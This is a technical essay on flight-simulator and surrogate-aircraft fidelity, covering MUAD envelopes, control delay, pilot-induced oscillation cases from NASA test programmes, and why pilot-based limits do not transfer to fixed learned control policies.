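Peahl and colleagues found that the equivalent time delay was often the critical factor in how pilots rated a highly automated aircraft. Flight experiments had already shown that added lag could ruin an aircraft's handling in the last 50 feet before touchdown. The military specification MIL-F-8785C, which adopted the equivalent-system approach, therefore limits the delay between the pilot's input and the aircraft's response to 0.10 seconds for Level 1, 0.20 for Level 2 and 0.25 for Level 3.

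The measured delay depends on where timing starts. Under the specification, the delay is timed from the force on the stick. Peahl and colleagues had no models of how the sticks moved under force, so they timed it from the stick's position, which leaves out part of the delay. Two teams using different starting points could place the same aircraft on different sides of the limit.

These limits also apply to an aircraft's total delay, not to the difference between two aircraft. Suppose a surrogate has a delay of 0.08 seconds and its target has one of 0.13. The surrogate meets the Level 1 limit and the target doesn't. If the delays were 0.02 and 0.07 seconds, the difference would still be 0.05 seconds, but both aircraft would meet the limit. We can therefore use the specification to show that a particular mismatch matters, but not to determine how much mismatch is acceptable in general.

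### Envelopes of unnoticeable mismatch

Wood and Hodgkinson, engineers working on equivalent systems at McDonnell, took up that general question in 1980. They reasoned that a simple model of an aircraft was good enough if a pilot could not tell it from the real one. According to *Assessment of Maximum Unnoticeable Added Lag-Lead or Lead-Lag Dynamics* (Butijn, Lu and colleagues, 2019), the two engineers combined data from several earlier flight investigations, including a 1970 fighter study by Neal and Smith. From the pilots' ratings they drew an upper and a lower limit for gain and another pair for phase. Added dynamics that stay between the limits at every frequency should go unnoticed. These limits form the *maximum unnoticeable added dynamics* (MUAD) envelope.

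Favaro, Rylko and Quaranta, in *Certification by Simulation of an eVTOL*, print a formula for each of the four limits. The one for the largest unnoticeable lag, for example, is the phase of

(475.32·s² + 184100·s + 29456.1) / (s² + 11.66·s + 0.0389) · e^(−0.0072·s)

Evaluating all four at a few frequencies gives the following limits, with the effect of a 50-millisecond delay beside them.

| Frequency (rad/s) | Gain limits (dB) | Phase limits (degrees) | Phase error from a 50 ms delay (degrees) |
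|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −6.6 to +16.9 | −57 to +136 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −1.7 to +2.7 | −14 to +30 | −2.9 |
| 3 | −1.4 to +1.3 | −18 to +17 | −8.6 |
| 10 | −3.6 to +3.5 | −44 to +24 | −28.6 |

The envelope is narrowest between about 1 and 3 radians per second and widens on either side. Feedback explains this shape. Let L be the combined response of pilot and aircraft around the loop. The aircraft's motion is then the commanded motion times L/(1 + L). A small percentage error in L changes this factor by the same percentage divided by the size of 1 + L. In slow corrections the pilot keeps L large. If L is 10, a 10 percent error in the aircraft changes the factor by only about 1 percent. In very fast motions L is so small that the aircraft hardly follows the command, so the error has little effect. In between, L has a size of about 1 and a large phase lag. With a lag of 135 degrees, the size of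 1 + L is only 0.77, so the loop makes the error about 1.3 times larger.

### A delay of 50 milliseconds

Suppose a host aircraft matches its target perfectly except that it responds 50 milliseconds later. The table shows that this delay stays well inside the envelope from 0.1 to 10 radians per second. By the same formula, it leaves the envelope only at about 25 radians per second (4 cycles per second), which is faster than a pilot can control an aircraft, so according to the envelope a pilot should not notice the delay.

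The 50-millisecond delay fails on the cost function, however. With 20 frequencies, its cost is about 43, more than twice the accepted limit of 20. The largest delay that passes is 34 milliseconds. Three-quarters of the cost comes from the three highest frequencies, all above 6 radians per second, where the phase error is largest but the envelope is fairly wide. The cost function counts each degree of phase error equally at every frequency, whether or not pilots are sensitive to it there.

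An error can also pass the cost function but fall outside the envelope. A 2 dB gain increase at only four neighboring frequencies, from about 1.8 to 3.8 radians per second, with no phase error, scores 16 on the cost function and passes. The envelope allows an increase of only 1.3 to 1.5 dB there.

In ordinary use, the cost function wouldn't penalise the delay, because the simple formula contains a delay of its own and the fit would absorb the 50 milliseconds, leaving no error. This suits an engineer who wants to describe one aircraft, but it hides a difference that someone comparing a surrogate with its target needs to know about. That comparison has to use the two measured responses directly or include the difference between the two fitted delays.

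### Testing the envelopes

The envelopes became a standard check on simulators and simplified models, although they rest on pilots' opinions from flights made for other reasons. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tested them by measuring what people do as well as what they notice. In their experiments, a participant sits in a simulator that doesn't move and watches a line that shows how far the aircraft's pitch is from where it should be. The participant uses a sidestick to keep this error small for 90 seconds at a time. The researchers then fit a model to the participant, who responds roughly according to

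K·(T_L·s + 1)·e^(−τs)

multiplied by a term for the arm muscles. K is how strongly the person reacts, τ is the reaction delay, and the *lead time* T_L expresses how much the person anticipates by responding to the error's rate of change as well as its size. If these numbers shift when the aircraft changes, the change has affected the person, whether or not he or she notices it.

In 2006, Mitchell and colleagues argued that the envelopes' limits depend on how quickly the original aircraft responds, which would mean that no single envelope could serve every aircraft. Matamoros, Lu and colleagues at Delft tested this in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Maximum Unnoticeable Added Dynamics* (2017). Seven participants flew two aircraft, a sluggish one like a big transport and a quicker one like a small plane. They flew each aircraft unmodified and with an added resonance at 3 radians per second, where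 the envelope is narrowest, at six different strengths.

For both aircraft, tracking error and the participants' gain first moved clearly outside their normal range between the fourth and fifth resonance strengths. At the highest strength, the participants reacted less than half as strongly as usual. The researchers found no sign that the effect of the resonance depended on the aircraft and concluded that one envelope could serve both within the range they tested.

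A study of seven people and two aircraft is too small to rule out a moderate dependence, and Matamoros and colleagues warn against generalising. They also regard their results as consistent with the envelope, which is harder to accept. The formula that Favaro and colleagues print allows the gain to rise by 1.3 dB at 3 radians per second. The resonance exceeded that limit at its second strength, with a rise of 1.6 dB, and reached 4.9 and 8.0 dB at its fourth and fifth. If the printed formula is correct, the envelope was several times stricter than these participants' behavior required, at least for a narrow peak in gain.

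Added lag had the opposite result. Butijn and colleagues gave nine students and staff members the quicker aircraft with eight different filters, four of which stayed inside the envelope. One of these four was

(0.03·s + 1) / (0.08·s + 1)

At low frequencies this filter behaves almost exactly like a delay of 50 milliseconds. At 3 radians per second the filter adds 8.4 degrees of lag and the delay adds 8.6. At 10 radians per second the filter adds 22 degrees. The experiment is therefore close to a direct test of the worked example. Participants tracked significantly worse with the filter than without it, and their lead time grew significantly longer, which means they had to anticipate more.

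With only nine participants and eight comparisons for each measure, a difference that just reaches the 5 percent level is modest evidence. Butijn and colleagues also report a significantly larger tracking error for an even weaker lag, equal to about 20 milliseconds. But their test statistic for this result, 32.5, is smaller than one of 36 that they list elsewhere as not significant, so the result for the stronger filter is better supported. The steady rise in error and lead time as the lag increased, with no jump at the edge of the envelope, is more telling. It led Butijn and colleagues to reject their hypothesis that people would change their behavior only outside the envelope.

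They also calculated how their strongest lag would affect a simulated person who could not adapt. Tracking error rose 22 percent when the simulated person kept the same gain and lead time. It rose 16 percent when the person adapted, but adapting required an 89 percent longer lead time and a gain about a third lower. Tracking error alone would therefore understate how much the lag had changed the task. Cooper and Harper gave a similar warning about measuring only a pilot's precision.

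The third experiment varied the aircraft itself. Fasiello, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Manual Control Adaptation to Variations in Short-Period Natural Frequency and Damping*, started from a model of a small Cessna business jet and combined five natural frequencies with three levels of damping. Fifteen people, three of them licensed pilots, flew all 15 versions. Only two of the 14 altered versions stayed inside the envelope, and those two grouped with the original on both ratings and behavior. This is the best evidence from Delft in support of the envelope. But for several versions outside the envelope, at least half of the measures of behavior changed significantly, while participants typically rated the difference 1 on a scale from 0 to 3.

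The ratings were noisy. In Butijn and colleagues' experiment, participants sometimes compared the unaltered aircraft with itself, and more than half of them reported some difference. The Delft researchers designed their experiments to measure behavior, and Fasiello and colleagues suggest that short back-to-back comparisons would better measure how noticeable a mismatch is.

Taken together, the experiments make the envelope look like a fair rough guide to what people notice, too strict for narrow gain peaks and perhaps too loose for added lag. They don't show that a mismatch inside it has no effect. A person who compensates for 50 milliseconds of lag without noticing still has to do the compensating. (Whether the limits mean anything for a policy, which may not compensate at all, is a separate matter.)

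### Rating a simulator for a task

Helicopter engineers had a further reason to distrust universal limits, because many tolerances in the European rules for helicopter simulators came from the rules for aeroplanes. A European research group found no clear justification for this, and found that the tolerances did not account for how long a task lasts or how aggressively the pilot flies it. Mitchell and colleagues addressed part of this problem in a 2006 study in which pilots held a simulated helicopter in a precise hover. The study produced new limits, called allowable error envelopes, that depend on the simulator, the task and how quickly the vehicle responds.

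A student pilot needs to learn habits in the simulator that will still work in the real helicopter, but the two don't have to feel identical. A group at the University of Liverpool and Canada's National Research Council therefore uses a *Simulator Fidelity Rating* in *Pilot Sensitivity to Flight Model Dynamics in Rotorcraft Simulation* (Timson, Perfect and colleagues, 2011). After moving from one machine to the other, the pilot rates how well he or she performed by comparison and how much he or she had to change flying technique. Together, these ratings determine the simulator's fidelity level for that particular task, with Level 1 the best. A desktop trainer could rate highly for one task and an expensive moving simulator poorly for another.

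Their trial changed only the flight model. A test pilot first flew a manoeuvre with the original model at least four times, until the performance was consistent. The researchers then altered the model and told the pilot only that something had changed, which could have been the motion, the picture, the feel of the controls or the model. After one run, the pilot rated how well the original had prepared them for the altered version. The pilot then flew three more runs, which let the researchers watch the pilot adapt, and finally gave a Cooper-Harper rating.

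The pilot gives the fidelity rating after the first run, before learning to cope with the change. By the fourth run, the pilot may fly the altered helicopter as well as the original and give both the same Cooper-Harper rating. Earlier work at Liverpool found that similar handling ratings are necessary for a faithful simulation but not sufficient.

Four test pilots flew the tests in the simulator, and two of them repeated some in a Bell 412 helicopter whose response, like VISTA's, can be changed by computer. One task was to arrive over a point and hover there for 30 seconds within 3 feet in each horizontal direction, 2 feet in height and 5 degrees in heading. The other was to accelerate from a hover to 40 knots and stop again. Timson and colleagues found that both the ratings and the amount of adaptation depended on the task and on how aggressively the pilot flew. The same alteration to the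 model can therefore be acceptable in one manoeuvre and not in another, and a single envelope cannot show that difference.

The fidelity rating suits surrogate tests better than noticeability does because it rates a move from one vehicle to another. But the rating requires a person who can report having changed strategy, and four pilots are too few to set general tolerances.

### Certification by simulation

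A manufacturer that wants to replace a flight test with a simulation has to convince a regulator that the model is close enough to the real aircraft, often in conditions where no flight data exist. *Building Credible VTOL Flight Models for Handling Qualities Certification by Simulation* (Favaro, Rylko and Quaranta, 2025) reports that regulators have accepted simulation evidence for helicopters case by case. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency now also lets simulators support some certification tests for electric vertical-takeoff aircraft.

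If a rule sets a numerical limit, the regulator can calculate a *confidence ratio* by dividing the *margin* (the distance between the predicted performance and the limit) by the *uncertainty* (how wrong the prediction might be). If a rule allows an error of 3 metres and the model predicts 2, give or take half a metre, the ratio is 2. The ratio must be at least 1, and higher if relying on the model carries more risk. But handling rules depend on pilots' ratings, and nobody can say how many metres of error separate a rating of 4 from a rating of 5.

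In their fuller study, Favaro and colleagues use the MUAD envelope in place of the missing limit. They start with the best available model and a range for each uncertain constant. They compute the frequency responses of many versions within those ranges, find how far the worst ones differ from the best model, and multiply that difference by the confidence ratio. If the result stays inside the envelope, a pilot shouldn't be able to tell which version is the true one, so ratings of the best model should hold for the real aircraft. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to reduce the uncertainty or have pilots fly the worst versions too.

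The researchers tried this on a model of a 7-kilogram drone with eight small rotors for lift. They varied 14 constants, including the mass (by half a kilogram), the thrust constant (by 15 percent), most of the aerodynamic constants (by 20 percent) and the rotors' delay (by up to 30 milliseconds). They compared 500 versions of the model with the envelope, using a confidence ratio of 1, the lowest allowed.

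The pitching response to a forward-speed command stayed inside the limits from 0.3 to 12 radians per second, except for small excursions in gain just above 6. In the vertical response to the same command, several versions of the model broke the gain limits in the middle of the range, where the envelope is narrow. In a simulated stop from forward flight into a hover, height varied more between versions than any other measure, and even the best model climbed more than the desired 1 metre. Checking only the pitching response would have missed the model's unreliable height predictions in this manoeuvre.

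This agreement between envelope and performance is encouraging but incomplete. Some of the versions the researchers had picked as critical were inside the envelope. They also had no flight data for comparison, so the study measures how wrong the model might be but not its actual error. An automatic controller with fixed settings did all the flying, so the study could not test whether a pilot would have noticed the differences. Favaro and colleagues deliberately used the original envelope to demonstrate the method, and they call for new limits designed for this kind of aircraft.

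In a second set of simulations, the researchers added a resonance like the one from Delft to the drone's speed command and varied its frequency from 1 to 6 radians per second. The resonance affected height error most between 1.5 and 3 radians per second, where it pushed some runs beyond even the adequate limit, and had little effect above 3. At 1 and 2 radians per second, some stronger resonances reduced the height error because the drone gained speed so slowly that it had less to lose, which made the stop gentler. A test that scored only height would have missed this slow response and rated the drone's control as improved.

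The method covers uncertainty about the target, which is the first premise of a surrogate test. A host aircraft introduces its own mismatch, which can add to the target's or partly cancel it. Suppose the host responds 50 milliseconds later than the model, and the real target responds 30 milliseconds sooner than the model. Either error alone would stay inside the envelope up to 10 radians per second, but together they put the surrogate 80 milliseconds behind the target, which is outside the envelope from about 9 radians per second. If the target instead responds 30 milliseconds later than the model, the mismatch is only 20 milliseconds. An engineer who checks the host against the model, and the model against the target, therefore still has to combine the two errors before comparing them with any limit.

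## What piloted tests on surrogates predicted and what they missed

Only flights of the target can fully check the model that a surrogate follows. NASA flew both surrogate and target in several cases, and the order of the flights affects how much each case proves. When pilots find a fault on the surrogate and it later appears on the target, the surrogate test has made a prediction that could have been wrong. That is stronger evidence than reproducing a fault already seen on the target, because engineers who know what to look for can adjust the surrogate until the fault appears.

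### Predictions made before the target flew

NASA's M2-F2 was a lifting body, a wingless aircraft like the HL-10. In 1965, pilots flew the NT-33A with a range of settings that represented re-entry vehicles, and one set matched the M2-F2. With those settings, the NT-33A was prone to a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, and Shafer writes that this led engineers to expect trouble in the M2-F2. In most aircraft, a roll dies out within a second or so after the pilot centres the stick, and the bank angle then drifts slowly. In the M2-F2, these two motions merged into one oscillation. Kempel (1971), in *Analysis of a coupled roll-spiral-mode, pilot-induced oscillation*, traced three severe oscillations during the M2-F2's 16 glide flights to this merged motion.

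The M2-F2 is good evidence that a surrogate can reveal a fault in advance, but it doesn't show that the surrogate was needed. Painter and Kock report in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the M2-F2 Lifting Body Flight Control System* that the aircraft oscillated in the conditions that ground simulation had predicted, but the prediction did not prevent an accident. According to Shafer, the M2-F2 oscillated twice well away from the ground without causing a problem, then a third time on final approach, which led to a serious accident. Kempel's summary places all three oscillations on final approach, just before the pilot levels off to land, so the first two may have been more dangerous than Shafer's account suggests.

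A surrogate can also show a fault that the target doesn't have. In 1984, pilots used TIFS to simulate the X-29, a fighter-sized research aircraft with forward-swept wings that had not yet flown. They ran into many oscillations, so engineers reduced the roll and yaw gains and the stick sensitivity in the main control system and its digital backup. A second, analog backup had also oscillated in roll, but the engineers didn't change it because they had little data on it. Pilots later tried to provoke that oscillation in the real X-29 by stopping at exact bank angles and flying in formation, but found no sign of it. Shafer attributes the difference to errors in the model of the X-29 and to the techniques that made TIFS, a large transport, respond as quickly as a fighter.

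The warning about the analog backup, the only control system engineers had left unchanged, seems to have been wrong. But the pilots tested the real X-29 at altitude, whereas the main worry had been the approach to landing, so they could have missed an oscillation that appears only near the runway. Engineers had responded to the warning about the other two systems by reducing their gains before the X-29 flew, so nobody could learn whether the original gains would have caused trouble.

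*Flight Test Evaluation of Techniques to Predict Longitudinal Pilot Induced Oscillations* (Bjorkman, 1986) describes NT-33A flights in which the original control system of the YF-17, a fighter prototype, produced a severe oscillation just before touchdown and a modified one produced none. The flights were part of a 1978 study, and the YF-17 had first flown in 1974, so they are not evidence that the NT-33A predicted the aircraft's faults. They do show that the NT-33A could expose a large difference between two control systems. A filter in the original system added 67 degrees of phase lag at 3 radians per second, roughly the frequency of the oscillation, while the corresponding part of the modified system added only 7. The difference is equal to a delay of about a third of a second.

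### The Space Shuttle *Enterprise*

On October 26, 1977, the Space Shuttle *Enterprise* was gliding in for a precision landing at Edwards Air Force Base when it began to oscillate in pitch and roll. In the late 1960s and in 1970, pilots had tested whether such a large aircraft could land as a glider by landing three surrogates, a B-52 bomber, a CV-990 airliner and an F-111, with almost no engine power. Those landings succeeded, and the Shuttle later landed as a glider too. But the surrogates matched only how steeply the Shuttle would descend. They responded to the stick differently from the Shuttle, so they could not reveal a fault in its control system. Shafer's history of the NASA centre lists no surrogate before the 1977 landing that imitated the Shuttle's response.

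In 1978, pilots flew TIFS as a simulated Shuttle to test an explanation that engineers had already worked out. The engineers suspected delay in the control system, the limited speed of the control surfaces, which added to the apparent delay, and the position of the cockpit. The Shuttle's pilot sat slightly behind the point about which the aircraft rotated, and so missed the jolt that a pilot farther forward feels when the nose starts to rise.

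The TIFS flights confirmed the effects of all three factors. This is weaker evidence for the surrogate than the M2-F2 flights, because the engineers already had a record of the real oscillation. TIFS was useful mainly because they could change one factor at a time, which would have been impractical and dangerous on the Shuttle. In 1979 they used it to try two filters meant to suppress the oscillation, and moved the simulated pilot 100 feet forward to see the effect. NASA installed one of the filters before the Shuttle's first flight to orbit, relying on TIFS to predict how it would work on the real vehicle.

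### One model on two simulators

The most systematic comparison is Grantham's (1989) *Comparison of Flying Qualities Derived From In-Flight and Ground-Based Simulators*, which tested TIFS against the Visual/Motion Simulator at NASA's Langley centre, a cockpit on a moving base with a television picture of a model landscape. Both simulated a jet transport using the same equations, which included its landing gear and the effect of the ground on its lift. On both machines, four test pilots flew 31 versions of the transport that differed only in how the aircraft pitched in response to the pilot.

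Because TIFS and the ground simulator used the same model, the differences came mostly from what the pilots saw and felt. The shortest total delay also differed slightly, at 150 milliseconds on TIFS and 187 milliseconds on the ground. No real transport with these responses flew, so TIFS served as the standard, although it was also a surrogate. The comparison therefore shows how much results from two surrogates can differ for the same model, but not how much either would have differed from results on a real aircraft.

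The pilots approached about 200 feet to one side of the runway, flew through a simulated gust between 100 and 50 feet, and tried to touch down gently in a marked zone. Grantham averaged their Cooper-Harper ratings for each version, although the scale's designers had warned against averaging them. The two simulators' averages were within one point of each other for 23 of the 31 versions on the approach, but for only 18 in the landing. If ratings in the same handling level also count as agreement, the simulators agreed on 25 of the 31 in both tasks.

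Pilots generally gave worse ratings on the ground. They were also more prone to oscillate there, especially when the stick commanded angle of attack instead of pitch rate. A manufacturer might find this reassuring, since an aircraft that passes the harder ground test should also pass in the air.

That reasoning fails for long delays. At normal stick sensitivity, pilots found the transport satisfactory with total delays of up to about 185 milliseconds on TIFS and about 315 milliseconds in the ground simulator. At 315 milliseconds, the TIFS ratings had already reached 6.5, the limit of adequate handling. An engineer who relied on the ground simulator could have approved an aircraft as satisfactory when it was barely adequate in flight.

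The result also depended on stick sensitivity. With low sensitivity, handling was satisfactory up to a delay of about 240 milliseconds in both the ground simulator and TIFS. With high sensitivity, pilots found no version satisfactory in the ground simulator, even without added delay. Oscillation was more common in the ground simulator without added delay, but more common in TIFS with long delays. Because the ground simulator's error varied in direction, subtracting a fixed amount from its ratings would not have corrected it.

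Pilots consistently descended faster at touchdown in the ground simulator than in TIFS, averaging 5.1 feet per second compared with 1.7. About 90 percent of the TIFS landings met the desired limit of 3 feet per second, but fewer than 15 percent of the simulator landings did. Grantham blames the simulator's television picture, which gave pilots little sense of height, and suggests that engineers expect touchdown speeds to be about 3.5 feet per second higher in a ground simulator than in flight. Earlier studies found that they were 2.5 to 3 times as high. The two rules roughly agree for Grantham's average landing but not for harder ones. If an aircraft touches down at 3 feet per second in flight, the first rule predicts 6.5 in the simulator and the second predicts 7.5 to 9.

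### How the task changes the effect of delay

Right after the 1978 TIFS flights, NASA added delays to the pitch and roll controls of its F-8. Pilots flew it in formation and made two landing approaches, one straight in and one from an offset that forced them to manoeuvre more aggressively. The offset landing was about twice as sensitive to delay as the straight one, and formation flying was much less sensitive than landing. One pilot scraped the tail on the runway while trying to go around. Shafer reports that the task had a large effect on the ratings, while the type of automatic assistance in pitch had only a slight one.

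A delay could therefore seem acceptable in a surrogate test in formation flight and still be dangerous in a landing. A clean result in such a test would also be weak evidence that an oscillation seen in landing was a false alarm, so the X-29's clean result at altitude doesn't settle the question.

In *An In-Flight Investigation of Pilot-Induced Oscillation Suppression Filters*, Bailey and Smith (1981) had pilots make offset landings in an NT-33A that flew like a good fighter, with different amounts of added delay. The pilots rated the aircraft 2 and 3 with no added delay, 5 and 6 with 90 milliseconds, 9 twice with 140, and 10 with 180. The 50 milliseconds between 90 and 140 turned an aircraft with adequate handling into one that a pilot could barely control, although the MUAD envelope counts a mismatch of that size as unnoticeable at the frequencies a pilot uses. The effect of a delay mismatch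 therefore depends on how much delay the target already has, as it does under the specification's limits on total delay.

Added delay had a much milder effect when pilots tracked a moving target on a display. Levison (1988), in *F-14 Modeling Study*, analysed tests in which three pilots did this with the NT-33A's simulation equipment, in the air and on the ground. An extra 180 milliseconds of delay increased the tracking error by about 25 percent when the aircraft responded like an F-16 and 21 percent when it responded like a C-141 transport. The same added delay had led to a rating of 10 in Bailey and Smith's landings. The simulated aircraft and the measures were different, so the results don't conflict. But the tracking errors alone would have given little reason to expect a loss of control in the landing.

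Levison's group predicted before the tests that errors in flight and on the ground would differ by less than 10 percent. For the C-141 the errors were 3 percent larger on the ground, as predicted, but for the F-16 they were 18 percent larger. *The Effects of Time Delay and Physical Motion on Manual Flight Control* (Gawron, McMillan and Bailey, 2010) describes a similar experiment in which pilots flew the NT-33A and then repeated the tasks with it parked. Added delay worsened both tracking and ratings more on the ground than in flight. The two reports probably draw on the same test programme, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

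Grantham had found the opposite, with pilots tolerating long delays better on the ground. The visual displays may explain the difference. In the NT-33A, pilots used a head-up display for the tasks both in flight and on the ground, and parking the aircraft removed the motion that pilots use to sense early how it is responding. In Grantham's comparison, the ground simulator moved but its picture was poor, and pilots who could not judge their height may have made less precise corrections just before touchdown. Because the two results conflict, pilots cannot be assumed to tolerate delay better in ground simulators generally.

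Two aircraft with the same total delay can also handle differently, depending on where the delay occurs. In the mid-1980s, pilots flew a Learjet whose responses engineers could program. Some of the delay came from the feel system, which gives the stick its resistance, and some from the computers after it. Pilots tolerated a large total delay if much of it was in the feel system, but rejected the same total if most of it came later. This study and a longer one in the NT-33A both led to the advice to treat the feel system separately, because a pilot can feel what the stick is doing.

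### A remedy for delay that failed on lag

After the Shuttle work, NASA tested whether similar filters would help fighters. The filter estimates how fast and how far the pilot is moving the stick, and it weakens the commands when those movements start to look like an oscillation. In Bailey and Smith's version, moving the stick δ inches from the centre (beyond a small dead zone) produces a command of

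(0.35 + 0.134·X·|δ|)·δ

X is normally 1, and the filter can lower it to 0.1. With the stick 3 inches from the centre, this reduces the command by about half, from 2.26 to 1.17. Near the centre it has little effect. One of the pilots suggested that this made the filter easier to notice in a landing, when the pilot holds the stick back, than in aerial refuelling, when the stick stays near the centre.

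Pilots flew four versions of the simulated fighter with the filters, two with an added delay and one with an added lag that had a time constant of half a second. The table gives the pilots' Cooper-Harper ratings for filters that took the stick's position as input.

| Simulated fighter | No filter | Strongest filter | Weaker filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 2, 2, 3 | 3 | 2, 2, 3 |
| 90 ms delay added | 5, 6 | Not flown | 5, 5 |
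| 140 ms delay added | 9, 9 | 4, 5 | 5 to 9 |
| Half-second lag added | 7, 7, 8 | 8 | 6, 8, 8, 10 |

The strongest filter greatly improved the fighter with the 140-millisecond delay and did little harm to the good one. The F-8 gave a similar result in 1980, when filters suppressed the oscillations caused by pure delay. But filters did not fix the aircraft with added lag in either programme. Shafer, who managed NASA's side of the NT-33A flights, writes that the filters made its handling worse, while Bailey and Smith say only that its handling did not improve much. The ratings, on which higher is worse, suggest some harm. They were 7 and 8 without a filter, and four of the five with a filter were 8 or 10, though the fifth was a 6.

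Bailey and Smith think the two cases probably differ because the lagging aircraft already responds too weakly to fast commands, and the filter weakens its response further. At 10 radians per second, a 140-millisecond delay and a half-second lag add almost the same phase lag, 80 and 79 degrees, but only the half-second lag also cuts the strength of the response to a fifth.

Suppose a target aircraft responds late to fast commands, and engineers represent this on the surrogate as a pure delay of 140 milliseconds. Tests on the surrogate would show that the filter works, with ratings of 4 and 5. If the target's slow response actually comes from a half-second lag, the same filter could leave it with a rating of 8. The delay would match the target's phase lag at one important frequency but would not reproduce the kind of slow response the target has. A pure delay can approximate the short lag of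 a quick actuator, but not a lag ten times as long.

Even the success with delay is hard to explain. During the best landings, the strongest filter kept X at 0.1 for almost the whole flare, when the pilot raises the nose to slow the descent just before touchdown. It hardly adapted to the pilot and acted mostly like a less sensitive stick. Yet when the engineers simply halved the stick's sensitivity, the aircraft still got a 9. The filters' ratings were also erratic. One pilot unknowingly evaluated the same filter twice and rated the aircraft 5, then 9. Other filters, which responded to how fast the stick moved, earned 8 and 10 on the aircraft with the 140-millisecond delay. In one of the evaluations rated 10, the filter never switched on, so the pilot was flying the unfiltered aircraft that had earlier received a 9.

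### Selected cases and planned comparisons

These cases can't give a reliable success rate for surrogates, because most of the aircraft above are well known for something that went wrong, and much of the evidence comes from people who worked with surrogates. Shafer's history is more credible than a list of successes because it includes failures, such as the X-29 and the unsatisfactory HL-10 simulation. But it doesn't give the number of surrogate programmes that found nothing, or describe how their target aircraft flew afterwards.

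False alarms are especially easy to overlook. Suppose engineers fly surrogates for 50 new aircraft, five of which have a dangerous oscillation. The surrogates reveal four of the five, but also oscillate when imitating nine aircraft that don't have the problem, so only four of the 13 warnings are correct. If the engineers change the control system after every warning, the nine false alarms look like faults caught in time, and the record appears to contain 13 successes and one miss.

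Misses are also hard to count. The YF-16, the prototype of the F-16, oscillated in roll on its first flight. *Analysis of a lateral pilot-induced oscillation experienced on the first flight* compares models of its original control system and of a version with lower gain, and finds that the lower gain was enough to avoid the problem. This would count as a miss if a surrogate had flown beforehand without oscillating. Without such a flight, the case is not evidence for or against surrogates.

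Planned comparisons avoid much of this problem, because researchers choose the tasks before they know the results. Grantham's study is one example, although it had no target aircraft. *Fidelity Assessment of a UH-60A Simulation* (Atencio, 1993) reports two comparisons with a target aircraft, the Army's Black Hawk helicopter, which was tested against a ground-based motion simulator at NASA's Ames centre. The first, in 1982, revealed a large error without an accident. The pilots' ratings in flight and in the simulator did not overlap on any task, and they generally rated the real helicopter satisfactory and the simulated one a level lower.

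Engineers then improved the models of the rotor, engines and controls. In 1989, five test pilots flew the helicopter and the simulator in close succession, on the same day where possible. They climbed and descended beside a target board, moved sideways between boards, and dashed from a hover to 60 knots and stopped. This time the ratings overlapped, and the model matched the helicopter's response well at the frequencies that matter most for handling. Despite the similar ratings, the pilots still complained about the simulator's motion and picture. The improvement also came after years of work on a helicopter that was already flying, so it shows that engineers can repair a simulation when they have a real aircraft to compare it with. Predicting how an aircraft will behave before it exists is harder.

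## Why limits set for human pilots do not carry over to learned policies

The pilots in these comparisons adapted their flying to each aircraft or simulator, which most learned policies cannot do. A policy's weights, the numbers that determine its output, stay fixed after training, and a policy without memory gives the same command whenever it receives the same observation. A mismatch that a pilot would compensate for therefore affects the vehicle's motion. The third premise of a surrogate test is that the remaining mismatch does not matter to this controller on this task, so engineers have to check that premise for the policy itself.

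### How a pilot adapts

*A Review of Quasi-Linear Pilot Models* (McRuer and Jex, 1967) describes the human pilot with simple formulas whose form and constants change with the task. In one set of trials, a person kept a displayed error small, as in the Delft experiments, while the experimenters changed what the stick controlled. Below, K is a constant, dividing by s means adding up over time, and multiplying by s means taking the rate of change.

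| What the stick controlled | Formula | What the person responded to | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | K | The error added up over time | 0.18 |
| Speed | K/s | The error | 0.14 |
| Speed, after a lag of a third of a second | K/(s·(s/3 + 1)) | The error and its rate of change | 0.16 |
| Acceleration | K/s² | The error's rate of change | 0.43 |
| A position that drifts away by itself | K/(s − 2) | The error | 0.07 |

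A trained instructor pilot flew all of these except the first, which a relatively untrained non-pilot flew. The responses differ, but multiplying each one by the formula for what the stick controlled gives nearly the same result:

ω_c·e^(−τs)/s

This is the *crossover model*, which describes the pilot and vehicle together as an integrator with a delay of τ seconds. The model holds only near the *crossover frequency* ω_c, where the gain around the loop is 1. The loop has the same form as the simple bank-angle controller with gain k, so it is stable only if ω_c·τ is less than about 1.57. A pilot keeps it stable by choosing a suitable gain and, where necessary, by anticipating.

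Suppose the vehicle in the second row of the table gains the lag in the third. The *phase margin* is the extra lag, in degrees, that a loop can take at its crossover frequency before it becomes unstable. With a crossover at 4 radians per second, the pilot starts with a phase margin of 58 degrees. If the pilot adapts as in the table and keeps the same crossover frequency, the margin falls only to 53 degrees. A fixed controller with the pilot's original gain and delay would be left with 23 degrees. If the fixed controller's crossover had been at 8 radians per second, the new lag would make the loop unstable.

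A pilot's rating describes the difficulty that remains after this adjustment. Johnson and Pritchett, in *Generic Pilot and Flight Control Model for Use in Simulation Studies*, write that this kind of control is hard to model mainly because the pilot can adapt. Lu (2018), in *Objective evaluation of human manual control adaptation boundaries using a cybernetic approach*, measured the adaptation itself by simulating a person controlling 505 versions of an aircraft. Lu drew limits around the versions that changed four quantities by less than a set amount: tracking error, stick activity and two constants that describe how the person reacts. The combined limits are narrowest at about 3 radians per second, as is the MUAD envelope.

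A policy with fixed weights has no equivalent of the last two quantities, because its rule cannot change. The mismatch therefore affects only the error and the commands. Limits based on pilots also give little guidance at the high frequencies that only a fast policy can use.

### Similar responses, different behaviour

The University of Liverpool's *Simulation Fidelity through an Adaptive Pilot Model* argues that you can relate the accuracy of a simulator's parts to the simulator's purpose only by using some measure of the whole. The same holds for a surrogate and its controller. A response curve recorded without the controller describes only one part of the loop, and two textbook examples show how badly it can mislead.

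Vehicle A responds to commands according to 100/(s + 1). Vehicle B is the same, with two added lags of 0.025 seconds each:

100 / ((s + 1)·(0.025·s + 1)²)

After a sudden constant command, both outputs rise smoothly to 100 and never differ by more than 4.5. Someone who overlaid the curves, as VISTA's engineers do, would probably accept the match. At the frequencies a pilot uses, the two lags act like a delay of 50 milliseconds, so the mismatch stays inside the MUAD envelope from 0.1 to 10 radians per second.

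When a controller issues a command equal to the error (*unit feedback*), Vehicle A settles within a few hundredths of a second. Vehicle B oscillates at 44 radians per second, or seven times a second, and its amplitude doubles about every half second. Near that frequency, the two lags together add 96 degrees of phase lag to the 89 degrees Vehicle A already had, so each correction arrives slightly more than half a cycle late while the gain around the loop is still about 1.

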